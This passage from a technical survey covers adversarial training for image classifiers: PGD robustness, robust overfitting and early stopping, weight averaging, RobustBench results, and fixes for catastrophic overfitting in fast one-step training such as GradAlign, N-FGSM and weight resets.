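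Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric explanation for why robust classifiers need larger networks. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, because the boundary has to stay outside the whole box of permitted changes around each image. On MNIST, they started with a network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks classified images accurately after natural training, but put every image in the same class after PGD training.

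Adversarial training raised the wide network's error rate on unaltered images by 7.9 points, from 4.8% to 12.7%, and the narrow network's by 13.3 points. In the conference version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues (2018) called the eightfold increase in computation per update unfortunate and left reducing it to later research.

### How far PGD can be trusted

The reason to trust PGD is that all 100,000 restarts per image reached nearly the same loss. In each run, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. The runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as random points within the limit and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the image. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

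Mądry and colleagues compared the resulting idea of security to modern cryptography, which defends only against attackers with limited computing power. Their attacker can use only the gradients of the loss. They argued that a network that resists PGD should resist all current approaches, because nearly all optimization in machine learning relies on gradients. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, and they published their networks as a challenge for others to attack.

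Restarts can be useful even when they reach nearly equal losses, because a small difference in loss can change whether the network classifies an image correctly. On MNIST, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20 starts, where the attack counted as successful if any start succeeded.

The CIFAR-10 network has held up well under later attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, lists its robust accuracy as 44.0%, only 1.8 points below the result for PGD with 20 steps. PGD therefore estimated this network's robustness well, although Croce and Hein found much larger gaps for other networks.

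PGD was a poor guide to the MNIST network's robustness under a different kind of limit, one on the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes). In the first version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy even at a length of 4.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They withdrew this claim in a later version, after other researchers had found that PGD overestimated the network's robustness. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, and no gradients, lowered its accuracy far more. The likely reason is that filters in the first layer had learned to threshold pixel values, which hides the gradient. Training against PGD can therefore produce gradient masking too.

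Resistance to PGD is therefore evidence only about the attacks that people have tried. Some training methods allow a proof that no perturbation within the limit can succeed on a given image, but the resulting networks are much less accurate. RobustBench includes one such network for CIFAR-10, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.2% and a clean accuracy of 44.7%.

### Robust overfitting

Mądry and colleagues report that their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy under PGD on its training images but only 45.8% on test images. The optimization had worked, but about half of the robustness did not carry over to new images.

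Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and measured robust accuracy throughout training. They cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images, measured with 10-step PGD, peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on the training images. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps rising or levels off, so people train for as long as they can.

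Robust accuracy declined in the same way on other data, by 6.6 points on SVHN, a set of street-level photographs of house numbers, and by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, both at a limit of 8. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust network at a limit of 4. Its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%, averaged over the last five epochs, with large swings from epoch to epoch. One-step training also showed robust overfitting, which is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting.

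The timing suggested that the learning rate was responsible, so they replaced the sudden cuts with smoother schedules. These made the curves smoother but did not prevent the decline, and the best robust accuracy was lower under every smooth schedule than under the original one. The sudden cut seems to produce both the peak and the fall that follows. A plausible reason is that large, noisy updates prevent a network from fitting individual training images closely. Removing the noise would at first improve robust accuracy by letting the weights settle, but would then let the network memorize the training images.

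Excess capacity is a less convincing explanation. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and found a large gap between the best and final checkpoints at every width, but the best checkpoint still improved with width.

#### Early stopping

The remedy is to use the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Choosing them by accuracy on test images would overstate the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them after each epoch and kept the weights that did best on them. For an 18-layer ResNet, these weights had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. Early stopping therefore recovers almost all of the peak robust accuracy and avoids the training after the peak.

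Of the other remedies, only more data did as well on its own. With penalties on large weights, the same network ended training at 44.8% or 47.0% robust accuracy, depending on the type of penalty. Blanking out a square in each image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images and their labels gave 50.9%. With 500,000 additional images, labeled by an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy averaged 52.9% at the end but varied widely between epochs, and the best checkpoint reached 59.8%.

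Early stopping also changed the comparison between methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which was considered a substantial advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code to the end of training, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% with the same network and test attack when they chose the best checkpoint on the test images, as had been done for the published TRADES result. Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020.

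### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, which follows the first one slowly. After each update, the training program computes

$$\bar\theta_t = \tau\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the current weights, $\bar\theta_t$ is the running average and $\tau$ is a number just below 1, such as 0.999. The attack and the next update normally use $\theta_t$ as before. The average takes no part in training, and only at the end does it replace the current weights as the finished model.

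If noisy updates make a weight jump between 1 and 3, it will be 1 or 3 when training stops, but its average will be close to 2. With $\tau = 0.999$, the current weights contribute 0.1% to the average, and the weights from 1,000 updates ago still contribute about a third as much. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch is 391 batches of 128, and the average mainly covers the last few epochs. Averaging needs memory for one more copy of the weights but hardly any computation, because it requires no additional gradients.

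Averaging the weights removes some of the noise that a cut in the learning rate would remove, while training continues in large steps. That may be why it helps against robust overfitting, since the averaged weights settle before the network can memorize its training images at a low learning rate. Early stopping is still needed, because an average of overfitted weights is overfitted too. RobustBench lists two entries from the same 2021 paper with the same type of network. The one marked as using a running average has a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 61.6% for the other, and is slightly more accurate on clean images.

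### Features shared between classes

Researchers still don't know why memorization reduces robustness so much. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest that it does so because the network stops using certain features. A feature here is one of the numbers that the last layer combines into class scores. Some features are useful for several classes, such as wheels for cars and trucks, while others are useful for only one, such as antlers for deer.

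To measure how much a network relies on shared features, Wei and colleagues attacked the test images and recorded how much each feature contributed to the score of the correct class. Averaging over the images of class $i$ gives a vector $A_i$. Two classes that rely on the same features have similar vectors, so the measure adds up the positive similarities between different classes:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\left(\frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2},\; 0\right)$$

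An 18-layer ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The measure was higher at epoch 108, when robust accuracy on test images peaked, than at epoch 70, but it had fallen considerably by the end of training.

Wei and colleagues explain this in terms of the loss. With ten classes and no information, a network does best by giving each class a probability of 10%, which gives a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A wheel detector that rules out everything except cars and trucks lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It can't lower the loss further, because it raises the scores of both classes and only one is correct. They argue that from then on, training favours features that belong to a single class and gives up the shared ones. The training loss continues to fall, but the network loses evidence that would have helped it rule out the other eight classes on a new image under attack.

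This would also explain why soft labels help. In knowledge distillation, another trained network provides a probability for every class, for example 80% car and 15% truck, and the new network learns to match both these probabilities and the single correct label. Training then no longer penalizes the network for using a wheel detector. Earlier work had used such labels to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Wei and colleagues found hardly any difference in shared features between the best and last checkpoints of a network trained this way.

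The evidence is mostly correlational. Shared features decline when robust accuracy does, but the decline could be a result of memorization rather than the reason memorization does harm. Distillation comes closest to an interventional test, but soft labels also make it harder to fit each training image exactly, which could reduce overfitting regardless of shared features.

### The leading results in 2025 and 2026

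In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8, none from later than 2024. The top network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, with 94 layers and 16 times the basic number of filters. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 for every original training image.

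*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different leader, MeanSparse, with 75.3%. MeanSparse adds an operation to the same WideResNet-94-16 after training. The 75.3% comes from the standard AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the added operation lowers it to 73.1%, below the original network's result. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse by the lower figure.

The effect of synthetic images is easiest to see in one type of network. The table shows leaderboard entries for WideResNet-70-16, in percent.

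| Year | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The entries also differ in other parts of their training, so the gains are not due to data alone. The 2023 entry used half as many synthetic images as the larger 2021 entry but scored 4.6 points higher, probably in part because its image generator was better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) concludes from earlier work that poor synthetic images limit the gains from larger networks and datasets. A large supply of new images should also reduce robust overfitting, because the network sees each image less often.

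RobustBench doesn't record the number of attack steps, the starting weights, or the compute. The amount of data alone suggests how much compute training these networks can take. If the attack takes ten steps, one pass through 300 million images requires as many forward and backward passes as 66,000 ordinary epochs of CIFAR-10. The rankings also give little evidence about starting weights. The highest entry with "pre-training" in the title ranks 60th, with 54.9%, but it dates from 2019 and used none of the synthetic images that put later entries at the top.

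The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk at the top of the leaderboard. The leading network is 1.5 points less accurate on clean images than the naturally trained wide network of 2017, while the PGD-trained network of that year was 7.9 points less accurate. The leader is still 5.8 points less accurate than the best naturally trained network of any design, which reaches 99.5%. Bunzel found published natural accuracies for the exact architectures of 41 leaderboard entries. On average, these entries were 7.9 points less accurate than their naturally trained counterparts, the same loss as in 2017.

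Robust accuracy probably can't reach 100% at this limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarizes scaling work in which robust accuracy grows with network size and data but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class and fool people too.

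## One-step training from scratch: the random start and the sudden collapse

After 2017, researchers mostly dismissed one-step training, because the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had classified no PGD images correctly. Wong and colleagues revived it in 2020 by starting the single step from a random point instead of the clean image. With this change and a shorter schedule, they trained a network to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. The method works at the usual limit of 8 but fails at slightly larger limits, where robustness to iterative attacks can vanish within one epoch.

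### From reused gradients to a random start

The idea came from the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives one gradient for the pixels and another for the weights.
3. Move the perturbation by a full step of $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the pixel gradient and clip it to the limit. Update the weights with the other gradient.
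4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch, for example eight times in all, and then take the next batch.

Each replay of the batch thus also serves as one iteration of the attack, as *SORA* (2026) explains. The perturbation is always slightly out of date because the weights change at the same time. On CIFAR-10, two replays gave 91.5% clean accuracy and 33.4% robust accuracy, eight gave 86.0% and 46.3%, and ten gave 83.9% and 45.9%. Training took about 800 minutes in each case.

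Wong and colleagues noticed that this method takes the same full-size steps as FGSM training and yet produces networks that resist PGD. A perturbation made for other images is hardly a sensible place to begin an attack, so they guessed that any start other than the clean image would do. Their version of FGSM draws a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for each pixel value, takes one step of size $\alpha$ and clips the result:

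$$\delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big\{\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_0, y)\big)\big\}$$

The experiments used an 18-layer ResNet on one graphics card. To save time, they used 16-bit numbers for many calculations and a learning rate that rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. This learning rate schedule lets training finish in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The table gives accuracy in percent at a limit of 8. The PGD test takes 50 steps and restarts ten times.

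| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| the same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 8 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0 | 42.4 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| the same, stopped early | 70.9 | 40.4 | 9 |
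| free, 8 replays | 78.4 | 46.2 | 21 |
| PGD-7 | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

Starting from the leftover perturbation worked almost as well as starting from a random one, so the guess about the start was right. The step size matters too. A step of 10 worked best. A step of 16 moves every pixel value to the edge of its permitted range, wherever it started, and training failed just as it did when the attack started from the clean image.

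In Wong and colleagues' experiments, one-step training with a random start reached 46.1% robust accuracy, while PGD-7 with the new schedule reached 50.7% on the same network. One-step training was about 5.7 times as fast but 4.6 points less robust, so these results don't support their conclusion that it is as effective as PGD training. The 46.1% does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that figure was for a different network.

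The schedule also accounts for most of the speed-up. To reach 45% robust accuracy, the original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware, PGD-7 with the new schedule took 17.5 minutes, and one-step training took 6.3 minutes. The new schedule cut the time by a factor of 284, partly because the network was also smaller, and one-step training cut it by a further factor of 2.8. An epoch of PGD-7 took 4.1 times as long as an epoch of one-step training, close to the factor of 4 that the formula $K+1$ gives.

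On ImageNet, one-step training of a 50-layer ResNet for 15 epochs, beginning with smaller images, took 12 hours on four graphics cards. Free training took 52 hours, or 39 with 16-bit numbers. At a limit of 2, robust accuracy was 43.4% with one-step training and 43.3% with free training. At a limit of 4, it was 30.2% and 31.1%. Clean accuracy was lower with one-step training than with free training, by 3.5 points at a limit of 2 and 5.0 points at a limit of 4.

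Wong and colleagues also computed robustness exactly, without relying on attacks, for small convolutional networks on MNIST. They used pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation limit of 0.1, a third of the limit used in training. The network's decision stayed the same under every allowed perturbation for 96.8% of test images after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. So the robustness was real, at least for small networks at this smaller limit.

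Tramèr and colleagues had also put a random step before FGSM in 2017, with each of the two steps moving every pixel value by half the limit, but their networks were not robust. In ten runs on MNIST, this recipe gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. With uniform noise and a full step, the average was 86.2% and the standard deviation was 0.8 points.

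### What the collapse looks like in a training log

The failures in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network first becomes moderately robust and then loses nearly all its robustness within an epoch or two. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded an example in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, using FGSM from the clean image at a limit of 8. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single step had approximated the iterative attack well.

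During the collapse, the training loss and the accuracy under FGSM look unusually good, so detecting it requires logging accuracy under an iterative attack too. A 2026 study by Chao Pan identifies a collapse from saved logs when accuracy under 10-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

One check that takes little compute is to run five-step PGD on a single batch after each epoch and stop training when accuracy under this attack drops. Stopping this way gave the 38.9% and 40.4% in the table, but clean accuracy was only about 71%, probably because training ended before the learning rate had come down. The check needs enough PGD steps to detect the collapse. After one collapse, accuracy under PGD with three steps of size 2 had risen to 86%, although the network misclassified nearly every image under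 PGD with ten steps.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps by making the examples more varied. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the network never trains on smaller changes and can remain vulnerable to them. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tend to lie further inside the $\varepsilon$ limit than those against a robust one.

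Andriushchenko and Flammarion refuted this explanation by training on PGD examples in which they had moved every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so that all changes were again exactly 8. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. Smaller changes are therefore unnecessary if the attack finds the right combination of increases and decreases.

They attributed the benefit to shorter perturbations. With a random start and clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

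$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

At a limit of 8, this gives 6.5 for a step of 8, 7.1 for a step of 10 and 8.0 for a step of 16. FGSM from the clean image also makes a change of 8.0, and training failed both there and with the step of 16. A straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance, so a smaller change is less likely to overshoot. If the random start helps only by making the change smaller, a shorter step without randomness should work as well. It did with early stopping, where FGSM with a step of 7 reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with a step of 8.

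In the same experiments, the random start helped only a little. FGSM worked up to a perturbation limit of 6 when started from the clean image and up to 9 with a random start, but at 10 robust accuracy was 0%. At a limit of 16, FGSM with a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy even with early stopping, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, but at higher limits than plain FGSM.

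### GradAlign: a penalty on gradients that change direction

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In an untrained ResNet-18 it was 0.85, which explains why one-step training works at first. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

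They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which was small enough for them to see what had happened. One filter became an edge detector, which greatly amplifies fine noise, and its weights grew much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify any responsible filters in deep networks.

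Their repair, GradAlign, therefore acts on the whole network by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Because the penalty is computed from gradients with respect to the pixels, lowering it requires differentiating again with respect to the weights. This made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

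GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every limit from 1 to 16, and also at 24 and 32. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it did so up to 12, the largest limit tested. It also prevented the collapse over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, though robust accuracy on test images declined slightly in longer runs, which is ordinary robust overfitting.

Other groups have had mixed results with GradAlign. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) measured 48.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8, two percentage points above the random start. But they had to adjust the weight of the penalty for every limit, and for a wider network on SVHN they found no setting that worked at limits of 6 and above. Some of those runs ended with networks that gave almost every image the same class. In a 2026 comparison by Mengnan Zhao and colleagues, all three GradAlign runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed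 at a limit of 16. Differences in training settings may explain the collapses, since the penalty needs so much tuning.

### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues found a cheaper repair by treating the noise as a change to the training image instead of a part of the attack. N-FGSM adds noise of up to $k$ to each pixel value and then takes a full FGSM step from there:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-k, k), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)\big)$$

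The usual settings are $k = 2\varepsilon$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the noise can reach 16 and the total change can reach 24, because N-FGSM doesn't clip the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.

Clipping would do harm because it can cancel the gradient step. Suppose the noise at one pixel is 12 and the gradient step adds 8, for a total of 20. Clipping reduces the total to 8, the same value that clipping the noise alone would give, so the step has no effect. When de Jorge and colleagues restored the clipping, robust accuracy fell, and it fell further with stronger noise.

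Both changes to the recipe contradict the idea that short perturbations prevent the collapse. If noise and step are unrelated, the root-mean-square change is about 12 at a limit of 8, 50% more than in plain FGSM, but the network stays robust. FGSM with larger steps and no noise still collapsed, so length alone doesn't prevent the collapse either. The noise has to grow with the step. With the noise fixed at $k = \varepsilon$, a step of 1.25 times the limit gave 49.7% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5 times the limit gave zero. Strong noise probably helps by keeping the loss smooth around the image. Plots of the loss after N-FGSM training looked like those after GradAlign, without the sharp distortion that appears in collapsed networks.

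Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at much the same fix by simplifying GradAlign. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, they first compared the network's class scores at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved training time and gave better results. They then found that they could drop the comparison and keep only the noise.

N-FGSM avoided collapse up to a limit of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN, with similar or better robust accuracy than GradAlign and a third of the computation. The usual settings failed in a few of the hardest cases. For a wide network at a limit of 16, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to $4\varepsilon$. N-FGSM was still less robust than PGD-10, and the gap widened as the limit grew. De Jorge and colleagues say PGD-10 takes ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, but if the weight update is counted, PGD-10 takes 11 passes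 and N-FGSM takes 2, a ratio of 5.5.

The paper is inconsistent about the random start on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8, listing it as a failure but also reporting 46.1% for it. That limit is evidently close to the point where this method starts to fail, so small differences in training can determine whether it does.

ImageNet results are even less settled. At a limit of 6, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.1%, while the random start reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the opposite, that the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. They couldn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain the difference.

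### Following the weights through a collapse

GradAlign and N-FGSM both keep the gradients useful, but neither explains why a network that was robust an epoch earlier doesn't recover. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the weights to find out why. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a limit of 8, and saved the weights and their running average ($\tau = 0.9995$) every 100 batches. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

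The table shows two sets of measurements from one collapse, taken 100 batches apart. The direction measure is the cosine between the training attack's perturbation and PGD's.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Direction measure | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Measurements taken every 25 batches show that the fall took only 75 batches. The direction measure declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall, which gave some warning, but nothing in the per-epoch records did so reliably. Clean accuracy probably rose because the attack had stopped working and the network was effectively training on clean images.

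Of the validation images that the network at first classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next-highest class. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second run.

#### The averaged weights

Pan recomputed the batch normalization statistics for the averaged weights, because the averaged network did no better than guessing with the old statistics. After the recomputation, its accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse.

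This result is not very surprising, because with $\tau = 0.9995$, 100 updates replace only about 5% of the average. The average can therefore hardly change during the collapse, whatever happens to the current weights. A more useful test is whether it stays robust afterwards. In the saved logs of the FastAT Benchmark, a 2026 comparison of about twenty methods, 11 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The average also collapsed in four of them, 6 to 24 epochs later, but never in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that could be checked from the logs.

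#### The flat path

Pan then measured the loss on the straight line from the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ to the current weights $\theta$,

$$\theta(s) = \bar\theta + s\,(\theta - \bar\theta), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

and recomputed the attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, and the collapsed weights did not have a lower loss than the average. On the paths measured after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, mostly beyond $s = 0.6$.

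Pan concludes that the collapse is a drift of the weights in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so the updates don't push them back. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that one-step training may reward weights that weaken the attack. Pan's evidence suggests that the collapse can happen without this reward, as long as training doesn't penalize such weights.

The path may be less flat than a 7.5% change in loss makes it look. Training used softened labels, which gave the correct class a target of about 60% instead of 100%. If the measured loss used them too, it could not fall below about 1.5, while guessing gives 2.3, so a 7.5% change would be nearly a fifth of that range. Accuracy under FGSM also rises sharply during a collapse, so one would expect the training loss to fall.

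The theory behind averaging the weights is weaker still. Pan argues, in propositions Pan calls informal, that random drift cancels out in the average, but makes the contradictory assumptions that the drift is stationary and that it keeps growing. If the weights follow a random walk, their plain average drifts too, with a third of the variance. The average then stays robust mainly because it lags behind the current weights.

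### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights stay robust while the current weights collapse, training can continue from the average. Pan measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, and replaces the current weights with the average when accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. Pan allows at most five resets and requires three epochs between them. Pan chose 8 points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below.

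The repair works only with a training method whose average stays robust, and Pan built one for the purpose. It uses one-step examples from a random start and the loss

$$L_{\text{CE}}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2,$$

where $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the network's scores for the clean and the adversarial version of an image, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ collect them for a batch of $B$ images. The first term teaches the network to classify clean images. The other two penalize differences between the scores, for the batch as a whole (through the sum of the matrix's singular values) and for each image. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest one-step methods that need two passes per batch instead of three, and about 2 for PGD training.

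Without resets, two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.7%. With resets, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.5%. This matches the accuracy of PGD training with averaged weights and is slightly above that of the best one-step methods in the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan co-authored.

All four runs with the repair succeeded, but three never triggered a reset, so the evidence that resets made the difference is weaker than it looks. One of those three used the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) as a run that had collapsed without the repair, so something other than a reset must have changed the outcome. Pan notes that even adding measurements can change which seeds collapse, and that four successes are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

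The fourth run is better evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, the weights were reset in time and the run finished at 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run finished at 7.9%. Resetting at epoch 18 without relying on any measurement gave 50.0%. The reset itself therefore rescued this run, provided it came early enough.

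On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the method reached 27.2% and 20.5% accuracy, compared with 26.9% and 19.8% for PGD training with averaged weights. No reset occurred in those runs, so the gains came from the loss function. Pan tuned the weights of its terms separately for each dataset. With the CIFAR-10 setting for the batch term, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 11.2%.

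#### Why resets don't save plain FGSM training

With plain FGSM training, the same repair reached only 38.3%, no more than using the averaged weights without resets. When the number of resets wasn't capped, there were 68 in 100 epochs. Pan argues that this happens because plain FGSM pushes the weights steadily in one direction, so the average follows them and each reset returns to a worse point than the last. The penalties on score differences are supposed to remove this steady push and leave only random drift.

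This leaves a gap in the argument, because the detailed measurements, including the robust average and the flat path, come from plain FGSM training, where the repair fails. The repair works for a different method, whose collapse Pan didn't trace in the same detail. A steady push also fits poorly with the claim that the training loss exerts almost no force in the direction of the collapse.

The repair can miss a collapse. In one run, accuracy under PGD stayed at 59% on the validation images but fell to 26% on the test images. Pan attributes this to memorization of the validation distribution, but that explanation is strange because the validation images were not used in training.

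### Examples that lower the loss, and hidden triggers

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) traces the start of the collapse to one-step training examples that lower the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-pixel example where a step of 8 took the loss from 20 to 4. Lin calls these abnormal adversarial examples. They appear when the decision boundary is slightly distorted, and training on them distorts it further, which produces more of them. In a run with a random start at a limit of 16, their number was closely associated with the collapse in epoch 9, and a penalty that suppressed them prevented the collapse.

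This account and weight drift could both be right, since a self-reinforcing loop could cause the steady push that Pan sees in plain FGSM training. The FastAT Benchmark tested the penalty independently, with modest results. A version named N-AAER reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 47.8% for N-FGSM and 48.0% for GradAlign. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so some runs must have failed.

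Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images, so that the network later assigns any image with the pattern to a chosen class. On this view, FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for the correct class, and a collapsed network classifies by the trigger instead of the image itself. This resembles what Kurakin and colleagues had called label leaking.

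To test the trigger explanation, Zhao and colleagues penalized whatever the perturbations of a class had in common. With a perturbation limit of 16 on CIFAR-10, training with a random start normally ended at 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, and adding the penalty raised this to 21.0%. The result is consistent with triggers, but it is weak evidence for them because many different penalties prevent the collapse. Their plots seem to contradict the explanation, since the perturbations of different classes were distinct in a healthy network and overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

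The comparison did suggest useful remedies. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, a standard remedy for backdoors, restored stable training in all three runs when it changed every layer, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. They also found that collapsed networks contain some unusually large weights. An ordinary penalty on large weights failed, but one that is tiny for normal weights and grows exponentially for extreme ones kept all three runs stable and gave 22.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD.

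They tried the same penalty on image sets deliberately spoiled by adding a fixed pattern to each class. When the pattern changed pixel values by up to 4, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7%, about as much as adversarial training did. When the pattern changed them by up to 8, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.6%, against 86.3% with adversarial training. The two problems therefore seem related when the pattern is weak, as the theory predicts, but not when it is strong.

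Other groups have tested the random start, GradAlign, N-FGSM and the penalty on abnormal examples, but the only support for weight drift and hidden triggers comes from experiments in the two 2026 papers themselves. Those two accounts also disagree about where the damage is. If a few extreme weights cause the collapse, undoing the largest changes should reverse it. When Pan restored the layers that had changed most to their earlier state, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the 40.9% before the collapse. But Pan used plain FGSM at a limit of 8, while Zhao and colleagues used a random start at a limit of 16, and nobody has shown that the collapse is the same in both settings.

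## Some twenty methods under one protocol: the 2026 FastAT Benchmark

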